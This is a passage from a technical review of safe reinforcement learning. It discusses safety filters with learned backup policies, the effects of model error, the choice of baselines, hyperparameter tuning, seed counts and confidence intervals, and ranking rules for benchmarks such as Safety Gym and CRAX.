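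In simulation, small violations still occurred in 0.1% of training episodes when ATACOM had the correct speed limits for the arm, mainly because the controller updated only 50 times per second and the arm did not follow its commands perfectly. The July 2026 paper suggests a similar cause for small violations in its simulated KUKA task, where the faster directional version exposed the limits of a model that left out motor torques.

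### A provable guarantee with a learned backup

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) uses learning to make a barrier method less restrictive. Yun and colleagues start with a small set of states in which a simple controller can provably keep the system. For their wheeled vehicle, these are states close to driving straight along the centre of the lane at 5 m/s. They then train a backup policy to reach this set from elsewhere. The policy receives a reward of $\beta^N$, with $\beta$ slightly below 1, if it arrives safely after $N$ steps, and zero if it leaves the safe area first, so it learns to recover quickly.

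The backup policy itself needs no proof because the system simulates it from the current state before each action. If the simulated vehicle stays safe and reaches the certified region in time, the state is recoverable. The filter then picks the action closest to the task policy's choice among those that satisfy barrier conditions along the simulated recovery. The task policy trains with this filter in place.

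The guarantee assumes known, deterministic dynamics and a starting state from which the backup policy can recover. Under those conditions, it covers every task policy, even an untrained one. The backup policy may crash while it learns, but only inside the model.

The tests used the winding path and the quadrotor loop from the section on fixed penalties. The table adds the methods missing from that section. CBF-RL uses a conventional barrier function, and model predictive shielding relies on a recovery manoeuvre. Each safety percentage covers 10,000 test episodes.

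| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Yun and colleagues, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Yun and colleagues, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

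Like the hand-designed backup, the learned one had no safety violations, and it roughly halved the error. On the quadrotor, it could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed backup, which let the task policy fly closer to the ceiling.

The tests used the same dynamics as the proof, so the perfect record confirms that the implementation works but is not evidence about a real quadrotor. Yun and colleagues have not yet tried the method on hardware. Their largest system had ten state variables and received its exact state rather than camera images.

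### Filters that block useful actions

A filter with a poor description of the safe region also blocks harmless actions. In an extreme case, CBF-RL's barrier condition for the quadrotor could adjust only thrust, not rotation, so it ruled out safe manoeuvres, and the error was six times that of the learned backup. A better safe set can remove much of this performance loss. In a separate study of the wheeled vehicle with a longer recovery time, Yun and colleagues' learned set covered 98% of the largest possible safe set on the cross-section they examined.

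Even with a perfect safe set, the nearest safe action may not be the best one. In the car example, if the policy outputs +2, 0 or −2 at 14 metres, the filter changes it to −3 each time, so the agent learns nothing from trying all three. Braking harder than −3 and turning early may also be better, but the filter never outputs that action.

Yun and colleagues found that training with the filter helps. When they added it to the quadrotor only after training, every episode was safe but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. But when they trained with the filter and then removed it, no episode was safe, because the policy had come to rely on its corrections.

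Theile and colleagues avoid the repeated corrections by first training a network to generate all the actions that a feasibility model allows. The agent then chooses only among these. In the car example, the agent's full range of outputs would correspond to accelerations from −5 to −3, each with a different effect. They report better results than with projection or Lagrangian methods, especially when the feasibility model was approximate. However, their network can still produce an unsafe action, so they claim faster learning but not guaranteed safety.

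Even a well-designed filter can fail, because a robot between several moving obstacles may have no safe action left. The open problems that Kushwaha and Biron list for barrier methods include these infeasible cases and deadlock, where a robot stays safe but cannot make progress.

### When the model is wrong

The filter's safety proof holds only if the car can brake at 5 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 4 m/s², the filter still classifies a speed of 10 m/s at 10 metres from the wall as safe, but the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s even under full braking.

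Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues tested this kind of error in simulated air hockey by setting the arm's maximum speed in ATACOM to between 50% and 150% of the real one. When the assumed speed was too low, violations generally decreased, but the arm hit the puck more slowly. When it was too high, ATACOM commanded movements the arm could not make, and violations increased.

In another experiment, a robot had to cross an area with ten obstacles moving in fixed patterns, using a hand-written controller with ATACOM on top. The table gives the share of 1,000 episodes in which the robot reached its target in time without a collision.

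| Top speed of obstacles, relative to the robot | Exact obstacle velocities | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Noisy estimates alone caused failures even when obstacles were slow. The robot also sometimes failed with exact knowledge when obstacles were fast, because it could not always get out of the way.

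Designers usually plan for the error. If they assume the brakes can slow the car at 4 m/s², it starts braking earlier but drives more slowly on dry roads. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues also prove that bounded disturbances cause only bounded violations under ATACOM. Both remedies need a limit on how wrong the model can be, which the agent must again know in advance. That is realistic for a factory robot, whose joint limits are in its manual, but not for a Point robot that can learn about hazards only from the cost signal.

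## Which baselines make a comparison informative?

A safe agent's return is hard to interpret without the returns of other agents on the same task. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, CSPO had the highest return on Car Button of any method within the budget, but that return was only 0.7. *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, lists a return of 17.5 for unconstrained PPO on a task of the same name, so CSPO had barely learned the task.

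No single baseline is enough, because each one controls for something different:

| Baseline | What a comparison with it shows |
|---|---|
| The same backbone without the constraint | How much return is within reach, and whether the budget binds |
| A policy that does nothing | How much safety takes no skill |
| The same backbone with several fixed penalties | Whether the task needs an adaptive method at all |
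| A tuned Lagrangian version of the same backbone | How much the new mechanism adds |
| An off-policy, model-based or filtered method | Whether a claim about few samples or few violations holds against methods designed for that |

### The same backbone without the constraint

The unconstrained agent should come from the same code as the constrained one. OmniSafe compared its PPO with the versions in two other libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. On the speed-limit task for the four-legged Ant, OmniSafe's PPO earned a reward of 4,296, Tianshou's 2,607 and Stable-Baselines3's 1,781. For the HalfCheetah robot, they earned 3,507, 6,299 and 5,075 respectively, so no library was best for both robots. Someone who took the Ant baseline from Stable-Baselines3 would conclude that OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian, with 3,262, earned nearly twice as much as an unconstrained agent, even though OmniSafe's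 own PPO earned 5,978 after the same amount of training.

A good unconstrained agent only approximates $J^*(\infty)$, the best return without a budget, but on a small enough task researchers can compute the best safe return directly. Hao and colleagues did this for a car that has to brake before an obstacle, where the state is only a distance and a speed. From 15 starting states, their method CCPO always stopped in time, and its driving cost was on average 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped every time, but its driving cost was on average 39% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CUP each failed to stop from at least one starting state. Comparing with the safe optimum separates the performance lost to the safety constraint from the performance lost to poor learning, which a comparison with PPO cannot do. However, results from a braking problem with two state variables may not carry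 over to a robot with dozens of sensor readings.

### A robot that stands still

In most navigation tasks, a robot that never moves earns no reward and touches no hazards. Some trained agents do worse than this baseline. On the harder level of Point Push, eight of the ten older methods that Wagner and colleagues tested had negative returns, because the robot earns negative reward for moving the wrong way. Those eight also had average costs between 5.8 and 35. When Wagner and colleagues name the safest method, they consider only those with a positive safe reward, which in effect requires a method to beat a motionless robot.

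The motionless robot is a more useful baseline when combined with PPO. In Ray and colleagues' 2019 tests, PPO-Lagrangian kept 0.24 of PPO's return at 0.245 of its cost rate. By a rough calculation that is not in their paper, a robot that followed PPO in a quarter of its episodes and stood still in the rest would have about 0.25 of PPO's return and 0.25 of its cost rate. On these two numbers alone, PPO-Lagrangian looks no better than this mixture.

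However, this does not prove anything about PPO-Lagrangian, because both numbers are averages that include the Doggo tasks, where its return was zero. They also cover different periods, since the return is measured for the final policy and the cost rate over all of training.

OmniSafe gives the final return and final cost for each task, which allows a fairer version of the calculation. If standing still has no return and no cost, a part-time agent with average cost $C$ earns

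$$R_{\text{part-time}} = \frac{C}{J_c(\pi_u)}\,J_r(\pi_u)$$

where $\pi_u$ is the unconstrained policy. The table compares this with the Lagrangian agents on the easier level of four tasks. Costs are in brackets, and each part-time agent has the same cost as the Lagrangian agent to its left.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | Part-time PPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | Part-time TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 13.0 (25.8) | 11.8 | 18.5 (23.0) | 13.6 |
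| Car Goal | 13.3 (21.7) | 12.5 | 27.0 (26.8) | 17.6 |
| Point Button | 4.6 (20.8) | 3.7 | 6.9 (31.2) | 7.1 |
| Car Button | 0.3 (55.5) | 2.6 | −0.4 (37.5) | 2.4 |

TRPO-Lagrangian clearly learned something about avoiding hazards on the two Goal tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's lead over the part-time agent on those tasks is much smaller than the spread of its scores (standard deviations of 7 and 9), and on Car Button both methods did worse than the part-time agents. On the Ant task, however, which limits speed, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 12, compared with 958 for PPO. Part-time PPO could match that only by running in about 1% of episodes. PPO-Lagrangian still earned 3,262, so it must have learned to run more slowly.

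Part-time PPO is a legitimate policy in a CMDP, but it does all its damage in a few episodes. A good safety measure should therefore expose it, and not all of them do. On the harder level of Point Goal, PPO earned 25.5 at a cost of 159 in OmniSafe's tests. Running it in 11% of episodes would give a return of 2.9 at a cost of 18, with at least 89% of episodes free of unsafe steps. SB-TRPO earned 2.4 at the same cost, with 68% of episodes free of unsafe steps. By return, cost and safety probability, the part-time agent wins. Safe reward reverses the verdict, because PPO rarely gets through an episode on this level without an unsafe step. The part-time agent would score close to zero and SB-TRPO scored 1.6. (The two sets of results come from different libraries, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.)

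A motionless policy can have a nonzero score, so researchers have to run it to find out what it scores. In the CRAX task Humanoid Height, Tomilin and colleagues set the reward at each step to the forward speed plus 1, minus a small penalty for effort. If a humanoid can lie still for all 1,000 steps without ending the episode, it scores about 1,000 and stays well below the ceiling. On the hardest level, PPO-Lagrangian's score of 1,984 is 51% of PPO's 3,868, but only 34% after subtracting 1,000 from both.

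Standing still can also be unsafe. In Spider Lift, the robot has to keep certain feet off the ground, so standing normally is unsafe. On the hardest level, five constrained methods had returns between 0.0 and 0.1, with costs of 1.1 to 1.6. The robot may tip over immediately and end the episode, but return and cost alone are not enough to tell.

### Stopping when the budget runs out

A slightly less passive baseline acts normally until it has reached its cost limit, then stops. Sun and colleagues proposed this method, called early termination, and OmniSafe includes PPO and TRPO versions of it. Both had an average cost of 25 or less on all eight navigation tasks.

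Their returns were surprisingly good. One of the two had the highest return of all 16 constrained algorithms on six of the eight tasks. On a seventh, Car Goal, only algorithms that exceeded the budget had higher returns. The table shows returns for three of the tasks, with costs in brackets.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO, early termination | TRPO, early termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, harder level | 2.0 (41.2) | 2.5 (40.8) | 6.1 (25.0) | 8.6 (25.0) |
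| Car Goal, harder level | 1.6 (13.8) | 3.6 (32.7) | 6.6 (25.0) | 7.1 (23.4) |
| Car Button, easier level | 0.3 (55.5) | 0.8 (37.9) | 4.5 (25.0) | 4.3 (25.0) |

The result makes early termination a demanding baseline for these benchmarks, but the main comparisons for CSPO, SB-TRPO and CCPO did not include it. The result doesn't make early termination a good safety method in general, because a simulator can always end an episode, whereas stopping a car in the middle of a junction doesn't make it safe.

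### Isolating the new mechanism

A new method usually differs from older ones in several ways, so the most useful baseline is one that differs from it in only one way.

CSPO nearly has such baselines. Without its extra correction ($\alpha = 0$), it becomes PPO-Lagrangian. If the correction ignores the length of the cost gradient, CSPO resembles an older method called APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. On Point Goal, Belouadah and colleagues measured returns of 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian, 23.1 for APPO and 23.8 for CSPO, all within the budget. A quadratic penalty thus gave about two thirds of CSPO's gain over PPO-Lagrangian, and the confidence intervals of APPO and CSPO overlap. The gradient scaling looks more valuable on the Ant task, where APPO's return was lower than PPO-Lagrangian's (2,961 against 3,134) and CSPO's was higher than both (3,232).

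A natural baseline for SB-TRPO is its own code run at a safety bias of 100%, where its ideal update is the same as CPO's. That comparison would have isolated the effect of the safety bias, but Wagner and colleagues varied the bias only between 60% and 90%. They also tested a CPO agent, but it differed from SB-TRPO in more than the safety bias. It used learned critics where SB-TRPO's main version used measured returns, and its solver ran 15 iterations per update instead of 50.

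Fixed-penalty baselines need a sweep over the penalty coefficient, since any single value may be a bad choice. Belouadah and colleagues argue that penalty methods depend on carefully tuned coefficients, yet they ran each rival that used a fixed coefficient with the same value on all nine tasks (20 for P3O, 10 for IPO and 0.2 for APPO). They used two values of $\alpha$ for their own method, CSPO. A sweep can also favour the adaptive method, as it did for Spoor and colleagues, whose best constant multipliers met the budget less often than the ordinary Lagrangian rule.

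### How much tuning matters

The CRAX hyperparameter sweep is the clearest evidence that an untuned baseline can mislead. Tomilin and colleagues started with settings from a PPO implementation tuned for unconstrained walking, then varied one setting at a time on three easy tasks, with three runs of 300 million steps each. The table shows how returns changed when they lowered the clip range from 0.3 to 0.1. FOCOPS does not use clipping, so it has one score per task.

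| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 33.9 → 37.2 | 34.0 → 37.3 | 34.3 → 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Point Push | 25.3 → 81.2 | 31.4 → 81.4 | 34.0 → 82.1 | 50.3 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 → 108.7 | 48.8 → 94.6 | 28.9 → 116.4 | 112.9 |

At the original setting, FOCOPS had the highest return on all three tasks. With the smaller clip range, all three PPO-based methods had higher returns than FOCOPS on Point Goal and Point Push, and P3O also did on Reach. Much of FOCOPS's apparent advantage in navigation therefore came from a poor clip range in the PPO-based methods. Tuning FOCOPS raised its return on Push to 71.2 at best, still below 81. The improved methods did not all meet the strict safety test on Push, with costs of 24.9, 25.1 and 25.9, but the excess is tiny compared with the change in return.

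Even when every method is given identical settings, the choice of settings can determine which one gets the higher return. On Point Push, FOCOPS had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian with the smaller entropy bonus (50.3 versus 25.3) but a lower return with the larger one (29.3 versus 70.1).

Settings of the safety mechanism usually mattered less, changing the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The exception was PPO-Sauté, which tracks the remaining budget with a discount factor. On Point Goal, a discount factor of 0.95 produced an agent that ignored the constraint, with a return of 36.9 at a cost of 99.8. Raising it to 0.999 gave a return of −0.6 at a cost of 0.2, which is slightly worse than a motionless robot would do.

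### What recent papers compared

Recent papers tend to include many constrained rivals and few of the simpler baselines. This is how four main comparisons were set up:

| Comparison | Unconstrained agent | Constant penalty on cost | Off-policy rival | Settings of older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomilin and colleagues (CRAX) | PPO | One value | SAC, in a separate test on four tasks | Mostly shared, with sweeps on three tasks |
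| Belouadah and colleagues (CSPO) | None | None | None | One per method for all nine tasks |
| Wagner and colleagues (SB-TRPO) | None | None | None | SafePO's defaults, with the budget set to zero |
| Hao and colleagues (CCPO) | PPO, in the training curves | None | FRI | Similar networks and amounts of training |

CSPO was compared with eleven baselines and SB-TRPO with ten, all of them constrained, on-policy methods. These comparisons can rank a method among similar ones, but they can't show how much return is lost to the constraint or whether replay would have reached the same result with less data. Wagner and colleagues attribute the difficulties Lagrangian methods have at a zero budget partly to the multiplier's initial value, but they ran PPO-Lagrangian with only one initial value, 0.001. Trying a few larger values would have tested that explanation and might have produced a stronger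 baseline.

Without FRI, the only off-policy baseline in the CCPO tests, CCPO would have had both the highest return and the lowest violation rate on Car Goal. FRI, which builds on SAC, had a higher return than CCPO on that task (30.7 against 28.6) but violated the constraint in 6.6% of episodes, compared with 0.5% for CCPO. On Racecar Goal, FRI's return was almost twice CCPO's, and it violated the constraint in 84% of episodes.

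Papers outside the on-policy family have filled other gaps in the baselines. Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with both on-policy and off-policy methods, which they needed to do to support their claim about sample efficiency. Yun and colleagues, who claimed zero violations, included two fixed penalties, a Lagrangian method and two other filters.

### One algorithm, three scores

Researchers can't fill these gaps by copying scores from earlier papers. Here are the returns of three older methods on the same two tasks, according to three sources:

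| Task | Method | OmniSafe | Belouadah and colleagues | Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 13.0 | 21.8 | 19.3 |
| Point Goal | CPO | 20.5 | 22.6 | 22.4 |
| Point Goal | FOCOPS | 15.0 | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| Car Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 13.3 | 27.7 | 25.8 |
| Car Goal | CPO | 25.5 | 26.7 | 12.7 |
| Car Goal | FOCOPS | 15.2 | 20.8 | 13.1 |

The first two columns differ even though Belouadah and colleagues used the OmniSafe library with the same budget of 25 and the same 10 million steps. Different averaging methods probably explain part of the gap. OmniSafe's figures are ordinary means from tests after training. Belouadah and colleagues used the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, over the last fifth of training. A few failed runs lower an ordinary mean much more than an interquartile mean. This fits the pattern on Point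 Goal, where OmniSafe's standard deviation was 7.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and only 1.4 for CPO, and the two sources nearly agree on CPO. It doesn't fit FOCOPS, whose scores also varied widely in OmniSafe's tests but barely differ between the two sources. Changes in the library's default settings could explain the rest of the gap.

The scores from Hao and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the others. They report how often episodes violated the constraint instead of the average cost, so it's unclear whether their agents were allowed as many unsafe steps. A different allowance might explain scores that were all higher or all lower, but their return for CPO on Car Goal is half that in the other two sources, while their return for PPO-Lagrangian is close to the higher of the other two.

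The source of a baseline score can affect the reported gain more than the new method does. Belouadah and colleagues trained their own PPO-Lagrangian baseline, which was harder to beat than the score on OmniSafe's page. CSPO's 23.8 on Point Goal is 2.0 above their baseline and would be 10.8 above OmniSafe's score.

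## What does a fair comparison require?

Well-chosen baselines do not help much if the methods train under different conditions. If one method gets more data, a looser budget, more tuning or a better starting policy, its algorithm can look better than it is.

### The same data and the same constraint

A fair comparison gives every method the same number of environment steps, because otherwise the one with more data seems to learn better. Computation can still differ because an off-policy method may make many more gradient updates per step. Researchers should therefore also report the number of updates and the running time. Yun and colleagues give the training time for each phase of their provably safe method. On one graphics processor, the backup policy for the wheeled vehicle took 14 minutes to train and the task policy took 4.35 hours. For the quadrotor, the times were 40 minutes and 12.75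 hours.

Even when methods are trained for the same number of steps, the choice of endpoint can favour one of them. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, cites evidence from Atari video games that the ranking of algorithms can change with the length of training. Publishing the whole learning curve makes it harder to pick an endpoint that favours one method.

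Every method must also be tested in the same way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found papers that compared their own method's best score during training with other methods' final scores. One such method, CURL, had appeared to beat an older one, DER, but DER scored far higher than CURL when both were scored CURL's way. Choosing the best checkpoint would be even more misleading in safe reinforcement learning, because an agent whose cost swings between 0 and 50 will have some checkpoint within a budget of 25.

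A shared budget makes a comparison fair only if the cost and the episode length are also the same. CRAX applies its budget of 25 to episodes of 200 steps on Reach, 1,000 on Goal and 2,000 on Push. If every unsafe step cost 1, the robot could be unsafe for 12.5% of the time on Reach, 2.5% on Goal and 1.25% on Push. In Safety Gym every unsafe step does cost 1, but in CRAX's Goal task the cost of a hazard zone grows as the robot goes deeper into it.

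Cost limits also vary between branches of the field. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the usual protocol for agents that learn from stored datasets, with a limit of 10 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 in two other simulators. A policy with an average cost of 20 would exceed both limits but meet those used in most of the comparisons described so far.

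Software defaults can change the task without anyone noticing. In some Atari games the player has several lives, and an episode can end at the first lost life or only when the game is over. Castro shows that this choice greatly affects the scores of DQN, a standard game-playing algorithm. Two popular libraries end the episode at the first lost life by default, and two others do not. Castro also recommends that all methods in a comparison use the same discount factor for evaluation, even if they train with different ones.

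### Equal tuning

Tuning can decide a comparison. In CRAX, for example, changing the clip range reversed the order of FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian on the Push task. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a much larger scale in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They tuned ten algorithms that learn from stored data, using up to 114 datasets and usually about 200 settings per algorithm and dataset.

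Tuning changed the ranking as well as the scores. On 49 datasets, the algorithm BCQ was ahead of IQL when both used settings from earlier papers, but IQL was ahead after tuning. In 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), so more seeds cannot make up for poor settings. But among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so seeds matter a lot after tuning.

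Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 settings as a practical compromise. In continuous control, most of the improvement in scores came within that range, but the ranking of algorithms took more settings to stabilize. Their agents had no safety constraint and collected no data of their own, so a safe agent could need a different number.

Tuning on a physical machine also does harm, as the search for a fixed penalty does. Suppose a team tries 25 settings for 10 million steps each, at a cost rate of 0.025. Tuning then produces 6.25 million unsafe steps, compared with 250,000 in the final run. A method that works without tuning would produce only 500,000 in total, even at twice the cost rate. When training is physical, the reported result should therefore include violations from tuning. In a simulator, it is enough to report the number of settings and environment steps.

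### What the agent knew in advance

A method that starts with demonstrations, a trained policy, a model or a known safe set has less to learn by trial and error, so its low number of violations may be due to that knowledge rather than to the algorithm. Yun and colleagues disclose the known dynamics, safe set and backup policy that their guarantee depends on. They also list methods with and without formal guarantees separately, which shows that SAC-Lagrangian reached its safety rate without such help.

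A fair comparison should also count data used before the main run. When Tomilin and colleagues started safe agents from a policy trained with PPO, they counted PPO's steps. A claim about safe training would also have to include the unsafe steps PPO took.

### How many runs are enough?

Two runs of the same algorithm can end very differently, because the starting weights, the layouts and the exploratory actions are random. To measure how much this matters in safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and seven methods that take cost into account on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks, with 20 seeds each. They calculated the 95% confidence interval of the final score for different numbers of seeds. The table gives half the width of that interval as a percentage of the mean, averaged over tasks, methods, reward and cost.

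| Seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three seeds, a typical return of 50 would have an interval from 30 to 70. Using more than five seeds narrowed the interval only slightly more on most tasks. With ten seeds, its half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, and about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway.

An interval can also be narrow by chance. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar results. Such similarity is likely when an algorithm fails only occasionally. If one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed 51% of the time, and ten will all succeed 11% of the time.

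The formula for the interval also matters. The example code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* extends the interval by 1.96 standard errors on each side of the mean, which is correct for large samples. With three normally distributed scores, this interval contains the true mean only 81% of the time, rather than 95%. Using the *t*-distribution corrects this by extending the interval to 4.30 standard errors on each side. This method still assumes roughly normal scores, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that common intervals can miss the mean when a few runs go very badly.

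A team can estimate in advance how many seeds it needs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, uses a standard calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. If the CRAX intervals use the *t*-distribution, $\sigma$ is about 7% of the mean on Point Goal and 42% on Point Push. Detecting a 10% difference would then take 8 runs per method on Point Goal and nearly 280 on Point Push. With ten runs on Point Push, a team could reliably detect only a difference of about half the mean.

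### Combining results from several tasks

Averaging over tasks makes better use of a few runs, since five runs on each of eight tasks give 40 scores. Agarwal and colleagues recommend four tools for this, after first putting the scores of all tasks on a common scale:

- A stratified bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the overall score. A program repeatedly draws runs at random from each task, with replacement, and recalculates the score. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.
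- The interquartile mean averages only the middle half of all runs.
- A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each possible value.
- The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task.

The probability that one method outperforms another can undermine claims based on averages. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, Agarwal and colleagues found only a 40–50% chance that UCB-DrAC would beat PLR, even though it had been claimed to be an improvement over PLR. Researchers using these tools still need more runs, because the bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs per task. One common version worked well with ten.

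The interquartile mean suits return better than cost, because the runs it leaves out may be the dangerous ones. If eight of ten runs have a cost of 20 and two have a cost of 100, the mean is 36, but the interquartile mean is 20, which is within a budget of 25. In quadrotor tests by Yun and colleagues, the interquartile mean of CPO's safety rate was 83.3%, although only 70.0% of all its episodes were safe. They published both numbers and the worst violation, which is good practice. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses interquartile means for both reward and cost in its main comparison. For safety-critical tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises researchers to add worst-case and tail measures.

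The choice of tasks can also change which method performs best. When Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of their 57 continuous-control datasets, the winner differed from the overall winner in 24.7% of subsets of 10 datasets and 15.5% of subsets of 20. Comparisons of safe methods often use fewer than ten tasks, and Hao and colleagues tested CCPO on four, all versions of the Goal task. Naming the tasks before training prevents a team from reporting only the tasks that favour its method.

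### The Safety Gym ranking rule

Return and safety still have to be combined into a verdict. Ray and colleagues proposed a rule for agents trained for the same number of steps. Any agent that satisfies the constraint ranks above any agent that violates it. Between two agents $A$ and $B$ that both satisfy it, $A$ dominates $B$ if

$$J_r(A)\ge J_r(B) \quad\text{and}\quad \rho_c(A)\le\rho_c(B),$$

with a strict inequality in at least one of the two. If one agent has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate $\rho_c$, neither dominates.

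In the 2019 results, CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods despite its much higher return, because its excess cost was 59% of PPO's, compared with 2.6% for PPO-Lagrangian and 1.8% for TRPO-Lagrangian. Ray and colleagues accept averages "within noise of zero" as satisfying the constraint, but they do not specify how large this allowance is. Some allowance is necessary because chance alone can give an agent that is exactly on budget a positive excess.

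The comparison between the two Lagrangian methods depends on the set of tasks. Returns and cost rates are relative to PPO:

| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian: return, cost rate | TRPO-Lagrangian: return, cost rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.24, 0.245 | 0.331, 0.265 | Neither dominates |
| Six recommended for small computing budgets | 0.38, 0.323 | 0.565, 0.322 | TRPO-Lagrangian dominates |
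| Point robot | 0.348, 0.278 | 0.565, 0.274 | TRPO-Lagrangian dominates |
| Car robot | 0.373, 0.238 | 0.374, 0.244 | Neither dominates |
| Doggo robot | 0.0, 0.218 | 0.054, 0.277 | Neither dominates |

On the six recommended tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates only because its cost rate is lower by 0.001. With three runs per task, that difference could easily be chance. Its advantage in return is much larger, so it is sensible to conclude that TRPO-Lagrangian achieved a higher return at about the same cost rate. A claim of dominance should require a confidence interval for each difference, not just two point estimates.

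### Near misses and arbitrary budgets

If every method within the safety budget ranks above every method that exceeds it, a small violation can outweigh a large gain in reward. On the hardest Point Goal task in CRAX, FOCOPS earned a reward of 63.6 with a safety cost of 26.6, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 7.0 with a safety cost of 18.8. With a budget of 25, FOCOPS ranks below both PPO-Lagrangian and a robot that never moves.

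That ranking makes sense if 25 is a real safety limit. It is harder to defend in a benchmark, because a small change would bring FOCOPS within the limit. If a part-time agent like those in the previous section used the FOCOPS policy in 93% of episodes, it would have an average cost of 24.7 and a return of 59.1, still more than eight times PPO-Lagrangian's.

A good first step is to treat the constraint as satisfied when the whole confidence interval for cost is below the budget, violated when the whole interval is above it, and undecided otherwise. This is better than adding a tolerance of one or two units, which would only move the cutoff. Papers should also report the size of violations, not just their frequency. SAC with a large penalty broke the quadrotor's height limit in 0.1% of the episodes that Yun and colleagues tested, but never by more than 4 millimetres.

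The method that violates a safety limit least often can differ from the one with the smallest violations. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents that adapt to new tasks without retraining and must stay within different cost budgets. On the Ant task, A-Lag exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes and Safe AD in 36%, but their average excess cost was the same because A-Lag's violations were about twice as large. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeded its budget more often than Safe AD but by less each time, and its average excess cost was lower.

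The second objection to the rule is that the budget is arbitrary. Nothing about the Point robot makes 25 unsafe steps acceptable and 27 unacceptable, and the method that does best at 25 may not do best at 10. The remedy is to train each method with several budgets, as Tomilin and colleagues did for PPO-Lagrangian, and plot return against measured cost. If one method's curve is higher everywhere, the choice of budget doesn't affect which method is better. If the curves cross, each method is better over some range of budgets, and the designer can choose the one that is better at the application's limit.

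A budget sweep describes the final policies. To compare safety during training, researchers can plot return against the cumulative number of unsafe steps, which shows how many an agent took before it reached a given return. *SHAPO* similarly plots return against cost rate on two navigation tasks, reports total cost on two walking tasks, and varies the multiplier's starting value to trace the trade-off between return and cost. Both plots require many runs, since testing three budgets takes three times as many as testing one.

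### A worked protocol

Suppose a team claims that its new off-policy method is safer than PPO-Lagrangian and needs fewer samples. A fair test could go as follows:

1. Before training, the team chooses a target return for each task, such as 15 on Point Goal. "Fewer samples" means fewer environment steps to reach the target. "Safer" means fewer unsafe steps by that point and over the whole run, with a final cost within the budget.
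2. It uses the six tasks that Ray and colleagues recommend, with the same simulator version, costs of 0 or 1, episodes of 1,000 steps and budgets of 15, 25 and 35.
3. It tries 25 settings for each method, chooses the best by the same criterion and records all steps and unsafe steps used in tuning.
4. It trains each method with ten new seeds per task and budget, which makes 360 runs. On each task, all runs have the same length, and the team logs gradient updates and running time.
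5. It calculates confidence intervals for the differences between the methods and also reports the worst runs. A run that never reaches the target stays in the results as a failure, because dropping it would make an unreliable method look fast.
6. It publishes every run and lists any demonstrations, pretrained policies, models or safe sets that either method used.

The other baselines from the previous section would go through the same steps. These are invented averages for Point Goal with a budget of 25:

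| Measure | New method | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps to a return of 15 | 2 million | 6 million |
| Unsafe steps by then | 80,000 | 150,000 |
| Return after 10 million steps | 20 | 21 |
| Episode cost after 10 million steps | 24 | 24 |
| Unsafe steps after 10 million steps | 280,000 | 250,000 |
| Cost rate after 10 million steps | 0.028 | 0.025 |

If the intervals confirm these differences, the claim about samples holds for this target. Whether the claim about safety holds depends on when training stops. At the target, the new method has taken about half as many unsafe steps as PPO-Lagrangian, even though a larger share of its steps were unsafe (4% against 2.5%). After 10 million steps, it has taken 30,000 more unsafe steps than PPO-Lagrangian, which dominates it under the Safety Gym rule.

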